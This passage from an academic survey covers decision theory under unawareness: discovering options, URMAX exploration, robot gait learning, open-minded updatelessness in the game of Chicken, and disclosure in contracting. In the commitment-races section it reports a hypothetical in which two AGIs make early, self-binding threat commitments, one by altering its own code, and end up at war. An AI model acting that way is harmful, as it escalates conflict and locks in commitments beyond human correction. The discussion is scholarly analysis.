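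The other second-place essay, by a writer using the name Impartial Partially, uses an approach called bottom-up bracketing. One asks whether each person would be better off under one option or the other, and sets aside everyone for whom the answer is unclear. This seems to favour helping people whose needs are known. DiGiovanni found the case for this version of bracketing partly persuasive, but doubts that it would settle many real choices. For instance, a donation to prevent malaria seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and the balance between them is again unclear.

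*Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West, 2026) challenges the idea that people cannot measure how much they are missing. In West's model, people know the relevant facts but have not had time to work out everything that follows from them, so it is possible to estimate and bound their unawareness. The model suits the conservationist but not the early industrialists, who could not have worked out the greenhouse effect from what they knew. A policymaker considering geoengineering may be missing both consequences of known facts and facts that could not be worked out from them.

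## A robot that can search for new actions

The policymaker's "??" column covered outcomes she might have missed, but she assumed her only options were to deploy or refrain. An agent can also be unaware of options, as when the conservationist was unaware of a chemical that would kill her cactus. Karni and Vierø give several historical examples. When Enrico Fermi created the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in December 1942, people already knew about electricity and explosions, but now they had a new way to produce both. The invention of option trading likewise gave investors new ways to make and lose money.

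### Building states out of options

Karni and Vierø build states from the agent's options and the possible consequences, so that each state specifies what every option would lead to. Suppose a robot has to get from the centre of a room to the wall. It can crawl or roll, and each would either reach the wall or fail. This gives 2 × 2 = 4 states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
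| **Crawl** | Reaches wall | Reaches wall | Fails | Fails |
| **Roll** | Reaches wall | Fails | Reaches wall | Fails |

With n options and m consequences, there are mⁿ states. If the robot discovers that it can also walk, the number of states rises from 2² = 4 to 2³ = 8. Each old state splits into one in which walking would reach the wall and one in which it would fail, so this is a refinement. If the robot instead discovers a third consequence, such as damaging itself, there are 3² = 9 states. Four are the old ones, and in the other five at least one option would damage the robot, so this is an expansion.

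Here, a new option adds a row to the table and also changes the columns, because the old columns record only what crawling and rolling would do.

Steele and Stefánsson's counting test classifies the same kind of discovery differently. Suppose the tenant realises that she could move in with a friend. She then has three options and two possible rent levels, so her four possibilities become six. None is longer than before, so the test counts this as an expansion. The two methods disagree because each of her possibilities includes only the one option she takes, whereas a state in Karni and Vierø's sense covers every option, whether or not she chooses it.

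Karni and Vierø's construction describes an agent's beliefs before and after a discovery well, but it leaves out much of how agents find new options. In the construction, a new option simply appears, whereas people often look for one because they suspect it exists. New options also tend to bring new consequences. Karni and Vierø treat sound recording as a new option, but hearing a dead singer's voice was arguably a new consequence too. The number of states also grows very fast as options are added. A robot with 20 options and two consequences already has over a million states.

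### Adding an option to explore

Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, let the agent search. They start from the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of choices that follow one another. An MDP consists of

- the situations the agent can be in, such as a robot's position and posture (computer scientists call these states, but they are not the states of the tables above);
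- the options it has in each situation, which computer scientists call actions;
- the probability that each option will take it from one situation to another;
- the reward for each such move.

A policy is a rule for choosing an option based on what has happened so far. The best policy yields the highest average reward in the long run.

Earlier learning methods assumed that the agent knew all its options and only had to find out what they did. Halpern and colleagues' agent starts with only some of its options and a special one called "explore". Exploring leaves the agent in the same situation but may reveal a new option. The discovery probability D(j, t) is the chance that the t-th exploration in a situation reveals a new option, given that j options are undiscovered there and all earlier explorations failed.

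This chance can rise, fall or stay the same as the search goes on. It rises for someone feeling for the power button on a new phone, because they have less surface left to try each time. It can fall for someone looking for a proof, because they may grow more doubtful that one exists. It stays constant for an agent that picks at random from a fixed set of possibilities.

An engineer could list every command that a robot's motors accept, so in one sense the robot may not be missing any actions. Halpern and colleagues distinguish this huge set of potential actions from the few that are useful. A robot that hasn't yet found a good way of walking can't factor it into a decision without searching further, so by Steele and Stefánsson's definition the robot is unaware of that way of walking.

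### When a search succeeds

Whether the agent can learn to do nearly as well as possible depends on how quickly the discovery probability falls. Suppose that one option is missing and number the searches t = 2, 3, 4 and so on. If each has a chance of 1/t² of succeeding, the probability that all searches up to number T fail is

(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × … × (1 − 1/T²) = (T + 1) / 2T

This never falls below 1/2, so half of all such robots never find the option, however long they search. If the chance is 1/t instead, the probability is

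(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/3) × … × (1 − 1/T) = 1/T

This falls towards 0, so every robot that keeps searching finds the option eventually.

| Searches so far | Still missing the option, chance 1/t² | Still missing the option, chance 1/t |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 55% | 10% |
| 99 | 50.5% | 1% |
| 999 | 50.05% | 0.1% |

What matters is the sum of the chances, because the probability that every search fails is at most e raised to minus that sum. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, while 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … never exceeds 0.65. Halpern and colleagues prove a general result, assuming that extra missing options never make a discovery less likely and that no single search is certain to succeed:

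- If the sum of D(1, t) over all t is finite, no method can guarantee an average reward close to the best possible.
- If the sum is infinite, a method they call URMAX learns to come as close as one likes, with any required probability short of certainty.
- If the sum of the first T chances also grows at least as fast as a multiple of the logarithm of T, URMAX does this in polynomial time, meaning that the time it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of quantities such as the number of options.

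The 1/t robot meets the last condition. A robot whose chance of finding the option on search t is 1/(t ln t) does not, even though these chances still sum to infinity. To halve its probability of missing the option, it must roughly square the number of searches, for example from ten thousand to a hundred million.

The negative result holds even for an agent that knows that exactly one option is missing and what reward it would bring. Similarly, a mathematician may know what a proof would be worth but never find it.

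URMAX adapts an earlier algorithm, RMAX, in which the agent assumes that anything it has not tried often enough earns the maximum reward. Acting on this assumption, the agent either does well or learns something. URMAX makes the same assumption about exploring until the discovery chances for the searches in a situation add up to ln(4N/δ), where N is the number of situations and δ is the acceptable risk of error. With 10 situations and a risk of 0.05, this threshold is about 6.7. A robot with a constant 1 per cent chance per search reaches it after 669 searches in a situation and the 1/t robot after about 1,220, but the 1/t² robot never reaches it.

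The agent does not need to know how many situations or options there are. It starts with low guesses and keeps raising them indefinitely, because it never finds out when they are high enough.

Without the assumption about extra missing options, knowing their number can matter a great deal. Halpern and colleagues describe a search in which j missing options all stay hidden for t searches with probability j / (t + j), so each option is harder to find when more are missing. An agent that knows at most 100 are missing can search 9,900 times and have at least a 99 per cent chance of finding one, if any exist. Without such a limit, no number of failed searches is strong evidence that nothing is missing. After t failures there might be 9t options left, in which case the probability of failing t times was 90 per cent.

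The most serious difficulty with the theorem is that the agent has to be given the discovery probability. It can't work out from a record of failed searches whether the sum is finite, because that depends on all the searches still to come. De Morgan's rule, which the tenant could use to estimate the probability of a new kind of ending to a lease, gives a probability of 1/t for something new on the t-th observation. An agent that applied this rule to searches would conclude that the sum is infinite, which is the favourable case. But 1/t would only be the agent's credence, and it will find the option only if searches really succeed that often. The agent has better grounds for its conclusion if it knows how the search works. For example, a robot that draws at random from a finite list has the same chance of success on every draw, so its sum is infinite.

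### Learning to walk

In *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020) tested the method on a simulated humanoid robot, 45 centimetres tall with 20 motors. The robot had to get from the centre of an arena to the edge, five metres away. A primitive action is a single basic move, which here sets a target position for each joint. A plan is a sequence of primitive actions treated as one option. Here, each plan has four primitive actions and lasts about half a second. With three positions for each of six leg joints, the robot has 3⁶ = 729 primitive actions and 729⁴ plans, or about 282 billion. A plan counts as useful if it moves the robot without making it fall, and most plans are not useful.

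Rong and colleagues ran one 24-hour trial in each of three settings. The robot tested plans at random in two of them. In the third, a human expert gave it hints: a rough order of joint movements that resembles human walking, a plan for standing up, and the advice that the mirror image of a useful plan is probably useful too. The expert also suggested finer control of the ankles, which made the list of plans much longer.

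| | Two positions per joint | Three positions per joint | Two positions, with hints and finer ankle control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Possible plans** | 17 million | 282 billion | 6.6 trillion |
| **Useful plans found** | 131 | 89 | 180 |
| **Best average gain per plan** | 4.3 cm | 6.8 cm | 8.4 cm |

The robot found more than 15 ways of reaching the edge without falling. The best was a backwards walk, which surprised the researchers, and it was about a quarter as fast as the best known gait for this model of robot. A simpler program that tried random sequences for 24 hours never reached the edge. Another, which looked for useful plans and repeated each one over and over, found one successful gait that was less than a tenth as fast.

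Each setting was tried only once, so the differences between the columns could be partly luck, but the benefit of hints fits the theory. Rong and colleagues prove that if a teacher keeps the discovery probability above some fixed minimum, the learning time depends on the number of useful plans rather than the number of possible ones. But the robot did worse with bad hints than with random search.

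The robot was also limited to plans on its designers' list. A coarse list may leave out the best gait, while a fine one may be too long to search, and designers often don't know beforehand how fine the list needs to be.

### Learning from someone who knows more

People often discover options because somebody tells them. Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Structured Decision Problems with Unawareness*, model an agent that learns from an expert. Their slides about this research use the example of a farm. The agent at first chooses only a type of grain and a fertiliser, but the full problem also includes pesticide, fungicide and harrowing, and consequences such as bad press.

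The expert watches the agent and stays silent unless the agent's average loss exceeds a set tolerance. It then names an action that would have been better in the last step, which may be one the agent had never considered. Advice can also show the agent that it is missing a fact. Suppose the expert recommends fungicide one year and advises against it the next, although the two years look identical to the agent. The agent can infer that the years differed in some way it can't yet see, and ask what the difference was. It asks a similar question when it receives a reward it can't explain.

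*Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) extends the method to sequences of choices. When the agent hears of a new option, it builds a model of what that option does and keeps its models of the others. It also keeps its estimates of how good each situation is, assuming they are a better starting point than arbitrary ones. A new fact is harder to add because the agent's past records do not contain it. The agent discards those records but keeps the relative probabilities it had drawn from them, in the spirit of reverse Bayesianism.

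They prove that the agent's average shortfall from the best policy eventually falls to the expert's tolerance or below, provided that every fact it could learn affects the best choice in at least one situation. In one experiment, a robot had to buy coffee and bring it to its owner. At first it knew only one of its four options, moving, and did not know about rain or umbrellas. In a larger experiment, an agent in a factory started with four of 14 options and thought its only task was to connect two parts, but it also had to match the quality customers wanted. It faced about 774,000 combinations of situation and option. In both experiments, the agent reached near-optimal behaviour faster than a version that discarded what it had learned each time it discovered something new.

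A more tolerant expert revealed less. With such an expert, the coffee robot never learned that it could fetch an umbrella, because doing so would have improved its results only slightly. In tests of the single-choice method on a problem with 36 variables, the tolerant expert never mentioned the last few options, and the agent learned more slowly and ended with a worse policy.

These results are better supported than those for the walking robot, because Innes and Lascarides repeated each experiment between 20 and 100 times. But their expert knows the whole problem and never makes a mistake. This setup suits an apprentice on a well-run farm, but it doesn't help with options that nobody has thought of.

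### When new options keep arriving

Sometimes an agent doesn't need to search or ask for new options, because people keep adding them. A program that recommends tutorials receives new ones all the time, and researchers keep developing new drugs for doctors to prescribe. In *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set*, Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2019) ask how such an agent can avoid learning from scratch after every addition.

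They assume that each option has a position in a hidden space, where a tutorial's position might reflect its topic, difficulty and length. Options that are close together have similar effects. If the agent always chooses the best of its current options, its shortfall from what it could achieve with every possible option is at most

γρεR / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the weight the robot gives to a reward one step later, ρ measures how quickly effects change with position, ε is the largest gap between neighbouring options, and R is the largest possible reward. As new options arrive from every part of the space, ε and the shortfall both shrink to 0.

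The bound is informative only when the gaps are small. If γ is 0.9 and ρ and R are both 1, the total discounted reward lies between −10 and 10, so the shortfall can never exceed 20. A gap of 0.01 limits the shortfall to 0.9, but a gap of 0.25 limits it only to 22.5.

The method divides the policy into two parts. One part selects a point in an estimate of the hidden space, and the other turns that point into an available option. Only the second part has to change when new options arrive. The agent trains that part by predicting which option led from one situation to the next, which requires no information about rewards.

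Chandak and colleagues say there is very little hope of using past experience if new options are unrelated to old ones. The assumption that similar options have similar effects can also fail. Rong and colleagues mention drifting, in which a driver takes a sharp turn by moving the steering wheel at precise moments, and slightly different timing sends the car into a spin. For such a driver ρ is enormous, so the bound provides almost no information about the value of an untried technique.

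### What a search is worth

URMAX aims at the best long-run average reward, so the reward lost to any finite number of searches eventually becomes negligible. An agent with a deadline has to weigh the reward lost to the next search against what the search might gain. Suppose a robot earns 6 per move, believes a missing gait would earn 8, and has about 1,000 moves left. A search uses one move and so gives up 6, while finding the gait would gain about 2 × 1,000 = 2,000. The next search is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 6 / 2,000 = 0.003.

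The robot's chance of finding a gait is its credence that there is one to find, multiplied by the discovery probability. If that credence starts at 0.5, each failure to find a gait lowers it by ordinary conditionalisation.

| | Discovery probability 1/t² | Discovery probability 1/t |
|---|---|---|
| **Failed searches before it should stop** | 9 | 17 |
| **Credence at that point that the gait exists** | 0.35 | 0.05 |

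The first robot should stop searching even though it thinks there is about a one in three chance that it is missing something. More failures would barely lower that credence, which never falls below 1/3. The second robot would be certain to find a gait if one existed and it searched forever, but it should still give up after 17 attempts.

This calculation takes the figure of 8 for granted. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, examine where such an expectation might come from, starting with options the agent has thought of only in outline. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange. "Divide the orange" seems to give each of them only what the other loses, until they notice that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. The gain from examining an option more closely is

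expected value of the best option afterwards − value of the best option now

London and Mohseni require the value an agent now gives an option to equal the value it expects to give that option after closer thought, much as Awareness Reflection requires for credences. Suppose a robot values crawling at 6 and walking at 5. It suspects that there are two equally likely ways of walking, one worth 8 and one worth 2, but can't yet tell them apart. Their average is 5, so the robot meets the requirement. Once it can tell them apart, it will choose the better one and get 8 instead of 6, so thinking further is worth up to 2. London and Mohseni's formula also weights each option by the agent's credence that it will choose that option, which this example leaves out. They prove that refining one's values in this way has a positive expected value under broad conditions. The formula doesn't account for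 the resources that thinking uses, so an agent has to subtract their value separately.

For options the agent hasn't thought of at all, they suggest a catch-all option, "something I have not considered", which the agent refines when it discovers one. The same formula then applies, but the robot can't carry out the catch-all the way it can start walking before deciding how to walk. So it is unclear what value the robot should give the catch-all now, and without that value the requirement about expected values gives little guidance. The robot might still estimate the gain by looking at how much earlier discoveries improved its results.

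An agent can also value an ordinary option for what it might reveal. In *Unintended Consequences*, where the governor's cobra bounty appears, Halpern and colleagues model agents who gain both from an action's results and from observations that improve their later choices. But like the governor, these agents don't anticipate evidence they can't explain, so they can't value an action for the chance that it will produce such evidence.

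Halpern and colleagues imagine a tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day, believing the sun would not rise otherwise. They have never missed a day, so every sunrise fits their belief. Skipping the ritual once would show them their mistake, but they see no reason to try because they are sure it would bring disaster. Similarly, a robot that is certain it knows all its options expects to gain nothing from exploring, so it never finds out if it is wrong.

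## Commitments and contracts between players who are not aware of the same things

The walking robot could search at its own pace because nothing in the arena reacted to what it knew. Other people do react, and a rival may gain by leaving someone unaware of a possibility or by mentioning it at the right moment. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) study this in *Open-minded updatelessness* using the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can either swerve or "dare" the other by driving straight on.

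In their version, one driver is a predictor who can work out exactly how the other driver, Alice, will respond to anything he does. He moves first, and Alice sees his move before making hers. Her payoffs are as follows.

| | Predictor swerves | Predictor dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice swerves** | Less than 0 | −1 |
| **Alice dares** | 0 | −10 |

The exact payoff when both swerve does not affect what follows. The predictor does best by daring if Alice would then swerve, and by swerving if she would dare no matter what he did.

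### Choosing a policy before seeing anything

If Alice waits to see the predictor's move and then takes her best remaining option, she will swerve whenever he dares, because −1 is better than −10. He foresees this and dares, so she gets −1. If she is instead a driver who dares whatever she sees, he foresees that and swerves, so she gets 0.

An agent who chooses in the second way is updateless. Ordinary agents conditionalise on what they observe and then pick the best remaining option. An updateless agent uses her prior, the credences she had before observing anything, to find the policy with the highest expected utility. She then follows that policy even when doing so looks bad.

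The standard illustration is a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays $10,000, but only to someone who would have handed over the $100 after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

An agent who conditionalises on tails sees only a loss of $100 and refuses to pay, while an updateless agent pays. The benefit of this policy depends on having chosen it from a good starting point, and Alice's starting point may have left something out.

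### A predictor who always dares

Some predictors might dare no matter what Alice does. Macé and colleagues call them "crazy", although such a predictor could have coherent reasons, for example a commitment based on an idea of fairness that Alice has never considered. Let p be Alice's prior credence that her predictor is crazy. A normal predictor swerves if her policy is always to dare, and a crazy one crashes into her, so

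EU(always dare) = (1 − p) × 0 + p × (−10) = −10p

If Alice's policy is to swerve when he dares, both kinds of predictor dare and she gets −1 for certain. If she is aware of everything from the start, she should therefore choose to always dare if p is below 0.1, and to swerve in response to a dare if p is above 0.1.

Now suppose that crazy predictors have never occurred to her. She commits to daring and is certain that the predictor will swerve. Then he dares, which makes her think of crazy predictors for the first time. A closed-minded Alice ignores the new thought and sticks to her commitment. An open-minded one asks what prior she should have had at the beginning if she had been aware of everything she is aware of now, and follows the policy that would have been best under that prior. With p = 0.2, the results are these:

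| | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aware from the start** | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Unaware, closed-minded** | 0 | −10 | −2 |
| **Unaware, open-minded** | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Open-minded Alice does as well as if she had been aware all along. She is still updateless, because she uses the predictor's move only as a source of new ideas, not as evidence about which kind of predictor she has met. If p were 0.05, she would still dare, since −0.5 is better than −1. A normal predictor would have foreseen this and swerved, so a crash would now be practically certain, but she would dare anyway. An agent who conditionalised would swerve at this point whatever p was.

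Another defect of closed-mindedness is that it does not always specify what to do. If Alice discovers a rule that forbids the move she had planned, her old commitment does not specify an alternative.

The open-minded approach needs a value for p, which Macé and colleagues leave to some other theory. Reverse Bayesianism can't supply it, because it fixes only the ratios between Alice's old credences. They mention dividing credence equally, which would make p one half, but call this unrealistic. They suggest it would be somewhat better for Alice to consider how evolution might have shaped the drivers she could meet. She might also discover better principles for setting priors, and they would like a future version of the theory to let her revise her commitments when that happens, too.

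### Rivals who choose what to bring up

Open-minded Alice gets −1 against a normal predictor, while closed-minded Alice gets 0. The normal predictor can simulate what Alice will do both before and after her awareness grows. He sees that if he dares, open-minded Alice will think of crazy predictors and swerve, so he dares. Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable in this sense if some adversary's best policy makes her aware of something new, and the policy she then considers best does worse against him than her old one would have done.

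The objection is that this brings back the problem better commitments were supposed to solve. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes agents who care only about the consequences of their actions. They give in to credible threats, and make threats whenever they expect others to give in, so each gains by committing before the others do. In Chicken, for example, the first driver to throw away the steering wheel wins. But the sooner an agent commits, the less it has thought about what it might be missing. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial general intelligences (AGIs) that each decide early on to punish bullies severely, but adopt slightly different definitions of a fair bargain. When they meet many years later, each regards the other as a bully and they go to war. Kokotajlo is not certain that this is a serious problem, but thinks threats may be more dangerous among AGIs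 than among humans because an AGI could bind itself by altering its own code.

If agents are open-minded, a rival no longer has to commit before they do. He can make a threat they have never considered, which may lead them to revise their priors and conclude that they should have planned to give in. So there may still be a race, but now to be the first to make others aware of an alarming possibility.

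Macé and colleagues accept that Alice can be exploited in their sense but deny that this shows a mistake. If she endorses her new prior, she would have planned to swerve had she been fully aware, and a normal predictor would have exploited that plan too. They also define a version of open-mindedness in which an agent revises a commitment only if doing so would not make it exploitable. In Chicken, an agent following this version always dares, so its expected utility is −2 when p is 0.2. They reject this version because it gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation.

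This reply is convincing if the number of crazy predictors does not depend on how people like Alice behave, but it is weaker if predictors can choose to look crazy. Suppose that 5 per cent would dare whatever happened and that another 25 per cent have publicly committed to daring because they expect drivers like Alice to swerve. If she counts both groups as crazy, she sets p at 0.3 and swerves. But the second group would not have committed if they had foreseen that she would dare, so they are normal predictors, p should be 0.05, and she should dare. Open-mindedness protects her only if she can tell the two groups apart, and the second group has an incentive to make that difficult.

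An open-minded agent might want to make itself closed-minded. Macé and colleagues think this would happen only if at least one of three things were true: being open-minded takes more computation, it might lead the agent to beliefs or preferences it now rejects, or other agents respond differently to open-minded agents. The third could easily be true, because other agents may find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment.

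Proposals to end commitment races altogether have not held up well. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could escape the influence of others by not simulating them until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author found a potentially fatal flaw and then claimed only that the proposal could keep a small clash between two commitments from becoming a disaster.

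### Demski's case for changing the prior

Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, argues that agents following updateless decision theory (UDT) have to be open-minded for a more basic reason. Suppose Omega comes back every week for another $100 and always refers to the same coin toss, which landed tails. An updateless agent pays forever because, judged by its original prior, each payment is as good as the first. Demski suggests that after a hundred weeks many people would feel foolish about spending so much for the sake of a world that never existed.

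In another example, an updateless agent starts with credence 0.5 that it will live on Earth, where it will face one counterfactual mugging, and 0.5 that it will live in a world of lizards who reward anyone whose policy is to refuse such muggings. Paying on Earth adds 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475 to the agent's expected winnings, so it will refuse if the lizards' reward is worth more than $4,950. It will refuse even when it is on Earth and sees no lizards. This matters because an agent must start with many strange hypotheses to be able to learn which world it is in. An ordinary agent can ignore the lizards once the evidence rules them out, but an updateless one may keep acting to earn their reward.

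One possible fix is a condition Demski calls Eventual Learning, which lets the agent ignore a fact for a while but requires it to take every fact into account eventually. Another is to treat the decision as a bargain between the version of the agent that sees heads and the version that sees tails. Suppose each version has $500, Omega will make five requests, and a fair bargain maximises the product of their final wealth.

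| Requests the agent pays | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 0.25 million |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4.2 million |
| **2** | **$20,500** | **$300** | **6.15 million** |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6.1 million |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent should pay twice and then stop. Demski offers this only as a sketch, and it doesn't work for a single mugging, because the version of the agent that sees tails gets nothing in return for paying.

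The main argument is that an agent can have a good reason to replace its prior. Suppose engineers want an AI to act on human credences and have narrowed these down to two candidates. If the AI acted on an even mixture of the two and humans really held the first, the result would be catastrophic. The AI should therefore find out which candidate is correct and switch to it. Demski thinks people are in the same position, because they are still working out which prior they themselves endorse.

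This is a persuasive answer to the view that an agent must trust the prior it starts with. It also justifies more revision than Macé and colleagues wanted, since they would have agents change their priors only when they think of new possibilities or better principles. But it doesn't show which revisions are safe. In the online discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one critic pointed out that a rival could punish an agent for changing its mind about which beliefs to endorse, as he could for any other change. Demski replied that over a series of decisions an agent can be updateless in some and learn from others, and so get some of the benefit of each. The critic agreed, but said the agent must still give up one or the other in each decision. Alice has only one drive towards the predictor, so Demski's compromise does not help her.

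Demski also questioned the common argument that agents should never update because any agent that updates has a reason to rewrite itself to stop updating. This argument favours updateless agents only if they have no similar reason to rewrite themselves, and Demski knew of no theorem showing this. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched some basic results on when expected utility maximisers keep their properties over time, covering several versions of updateless decision theory.

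### Why two players need more than one list of states

A theorist can describe a single agent's growing awareness by replacing a small table with a larger one. Chicken is harder to describe because the predictor's decision to dare depends on what is missing from Alice's table. The model has to contain both the full table and Alice's smaller one, along with the predictor's knowledge of how they differ.

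A standard set of states cannot do this, because Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini proved that nobody in such a model is ever unaware of anything. Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper avoided this result in 2006 by using several sets of states, ordered by how much they can describe. Schipper's *Preference-Based Unawareness* (2011) gives a short account of the construction. Two sets are enough for Alice, a richer one that includes the predictor's type and a poorer one that leaves it out.

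| State in the richer set | The same state with the type deleted |
|---|---|
| He dares and is crazy | He dares |
| He dares and is normal | He dares |
| He swerves and is normal | He swerves |

The rules for deleting detail link each richer state to a state in the poorer set. "He dares" is true in one state of the poorer set and in the two richer states that reduce to it. "He is crazy" is true in one richer state and false in the other two, but it is neither true nor false in the poorer set, because the states there don't describe whether he is crazy. In the standard model, every event is either true or false in every state.

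Suppose that the predictor is normal and swerves. The actual state belongs to the richer set, but the only state Alice considers possible is "he swerves" in the poorer one. She knows that he swerves, because this is true in every state she considers possible. She doesn't know that he is normal, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know it, because she lacks the words to express either claim. If Alice were merely uncertain about his type, she would consider several states in the richer set possible.

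The last of the impossibility proof's four assumptions, that an agent knows whatever is true in every state, is the only one that fails here. Alice knows such things only if she is aware of the concepts involved, so she doesn't even know that the predictor is "either crazy or not crazy". The proof therefore fails at its last step. This assumption also seems the right one to give up, because it is somewhat odd to credit her with knowing a sentence she can't formulate.

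In games, each level of awareness also needs its own game tree, a diagram of who can move when. After a move in a larger tree, a player may still see only a smaller one. Alice starts with a tree that has no crazy predictors, and she comes to see the larger tree that includes them if the predictor dares, but not if he swerves. Her full policy therefore has to cover three situations: he swerves, he dares and she is still unaware, and he dares and she has become aware. The predictor simulates all three, although Alice can at first conceive of only two.

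This construction includes a richest set of states from the beginning, but two people may have no such common description. *Do You Know What I Mean?* (Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin, 2026) starts from two languages instead. In its example, one trader describes oil prices in steps of $10 and another in steps of 100 yuan, which equals $15. The second trader's "between 500 and 700 yuan" means $75 to $105, which the first can't express exactly. The widest range the first trader can express within it is $80 to $100, and the narrowest that contains it is $70 to $110. If the first trader has credences about dollar prices, the credences in these two ranges are lower and upper limits for the credence in the second trader's claim.

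If only the second trader realises that oil prices can be negative, as they briefly were early in the Covid pandemic, then "below 200 yuan" in that trader's language includes negative prices, which no statement in the first trader's language covers. Guerdjikova and colleagues prove that a single set of states can represent both languages exactly when translations between them meet certain consistency conditions. A theorist can therefore sometimes construct the richest set of states from what the players say to each other, instead of assuming it.

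### What a contractor should reveal

Francetich and Schipper use game trees of this kind for the buyer of a weapon system who has not thought of all the costs a contractor might face. In their main example, the contractor's cost is 0.99, 1.99 or 2.99 per unit. He knows which, and the buyer does not. She is also unaware that it could be 2.99, perhaps because she has overlooked a component that sometimes adds 1 to the cost. The game has three steps:

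1. The contractor either mentions the missing cost or stays silent.
2. The buyer offers a list of contracts, each with a quantity and a total payment.
3. The contractor accepts one of them or walks away.

Mentioning the cost is different from claiming to have it. He tells her only that some contractors have costs of 2.99.

Suppose q units are worth 50q − 0.25q² to the buyer, a formula from another of Francetich and Schipper's examples, and she considers the costs she is aware of equally likely. If the contractor stays silent, their method gives two contracts: 94 units for 188, meant for a contractor with a cost of 1.99, and 98 units for 192, meant for one with a cost of 0.99. The contractor with the lower cost makes a profit of 192 − 98 × 0.99 = 94.98. The buyer has to leave him this much because he could otherwise claim a cost of 1.99 and take the other contract. A contractor with a cost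 of 2.99 would lose money on either contract, so he rejects both.

If he mentions the cost of 2.99, she gives each of the three costs a credence of one third and adds a contract for 90 units at a price of 270. Both cheaper contractors could now pretend to have a cost of 2.99, so she has to raise both old payments by 90, to 278 and 282. The quantities stay the same. The table shows each contractor's profit and repeats the calculation for a buyer who is instead unaware of the lowest cost.

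| Contractor's cost per unit | Unaware of 2.99: he is silent | Unaware of 2.99: he tells her | Unaware of 0.99: he is silent | Unaware of 0.99: he tells her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.99** | 94.98 | **184.98** | **188.96** | 184.98 |
| **1.99** | 0.94 | **90.94** | **92.96** | 90.94 |
| **2.99** | 0 | **0.90** | **0.92** | 0.90 |

Every contractor gains by mentioning a high cost the buyer has missed, because it makes the other costs look low. The buyer gains too. She pays the cheaper contractors 90 more, but she gets 2,475 − 270 = 2,205 from a contractor who would otherwise have turned down the contract. If she has missed a low cost, nobody has a reason to tell her, because every contractor loses when the other costs look high by comparison.

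### What the buyer may believe after being told

The figures assume that her credences go from one half each to one third each. But she might wonder why he told her, and conclude that only an expensive contractor would have done so. Francetich and Schipper place five restrictions on her beliefs:

- She is certain that the contractor sent the message she received, so she considers only strategies that would have led to it.
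- Her credences have a single peak. More exactly, for any three neighbouring costs, the square of the middle credence is at least the product of the other two. Credences of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 break this rule, because 0.04 is less than 0.16.
- Reverse Bayesianism holds for the costs she has not ruled out.
- If the highest or lowest cost is new to her, she gives it some credence.
- If she hears of higher costs, the range of costs she takes seriously does not move down.

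The rules still allow her to exclude the cheaper contractors, so the rest of the argument depends on their incentives. A contractor with a cost of 2.99 has nothing to lose and will speak. One with a cost of 1.99 gains by speaking under every belief the rules permit, so she can't exclude him either. The cheapest contractor might have stayed silent if he expected her to believe that only the most expensive one would speak, but she can no longer believe that, so he speaks too. She should therefore treat all three costs as possible, and reverse Bayesianism preserves the even odds between the first two.

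Francetich and Schipper eliminate strategies in this way instead of looking for an equilibrium, which is the more common method, because equilibrium analysis assumes that players already have settled expectations about each other. A buyer who has just learned that she misunderstood the situation is unlikely to have such expectations.

With more than three possible costs, a low-cost contractor may prefer to stay silent. Suppose costs run from 0.99 to 4.99 in steps of 1 and the buyer is unaware only of the highest. Her credences in the other four, from lowest to highest, are 0.05, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.50. The contractor with the lowest cost makes 278.98 if he stays silent. If he speaks, the rules allow her to conclude that his cost is either 3.99, with credence 89/91, or 4.99, with credence 2/91. She then drops the contract meant for him, and his best remaining option is the one meant for a cost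 of 3.99, which earns him 277.92, or 1.06 less than silence. Francetich and Schipper prove that a contractor always speaks if his own cost is missing from the buyer's list of lower costs, but this example shows that the result does not extend to other contractors.

The buyer's unawareness also protects contractors who keep quiet. In ordinary models of disclosure, buyers are suspicious of a silent seller, because a seller with good news would have shared it. Francetich and Schipper note that this reasoning fails when the buyer is unaware of what the seller could have disclosed. The buyer who has missed the cost of 0.99 doesn't realize that the contractor has anything to disclose. If she suspected that her list was incomplete, as the policymaker considering geoengineering did, she could at least ask, or invite a second contractor to bid.

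### Auctions that pool what the bidders know

Pram and Schipper (2025), in *Mechanism Design under Unawareness*, show what a buyer can gain from having several bidders. Mechanism design is the study of how to write rules that lead people who follow their own interests to produce a result the designer wants. The buyer wants to hire the contractor whose actual cost of doing the job is lowest, but perhaps no bidder knows everything the job involves.

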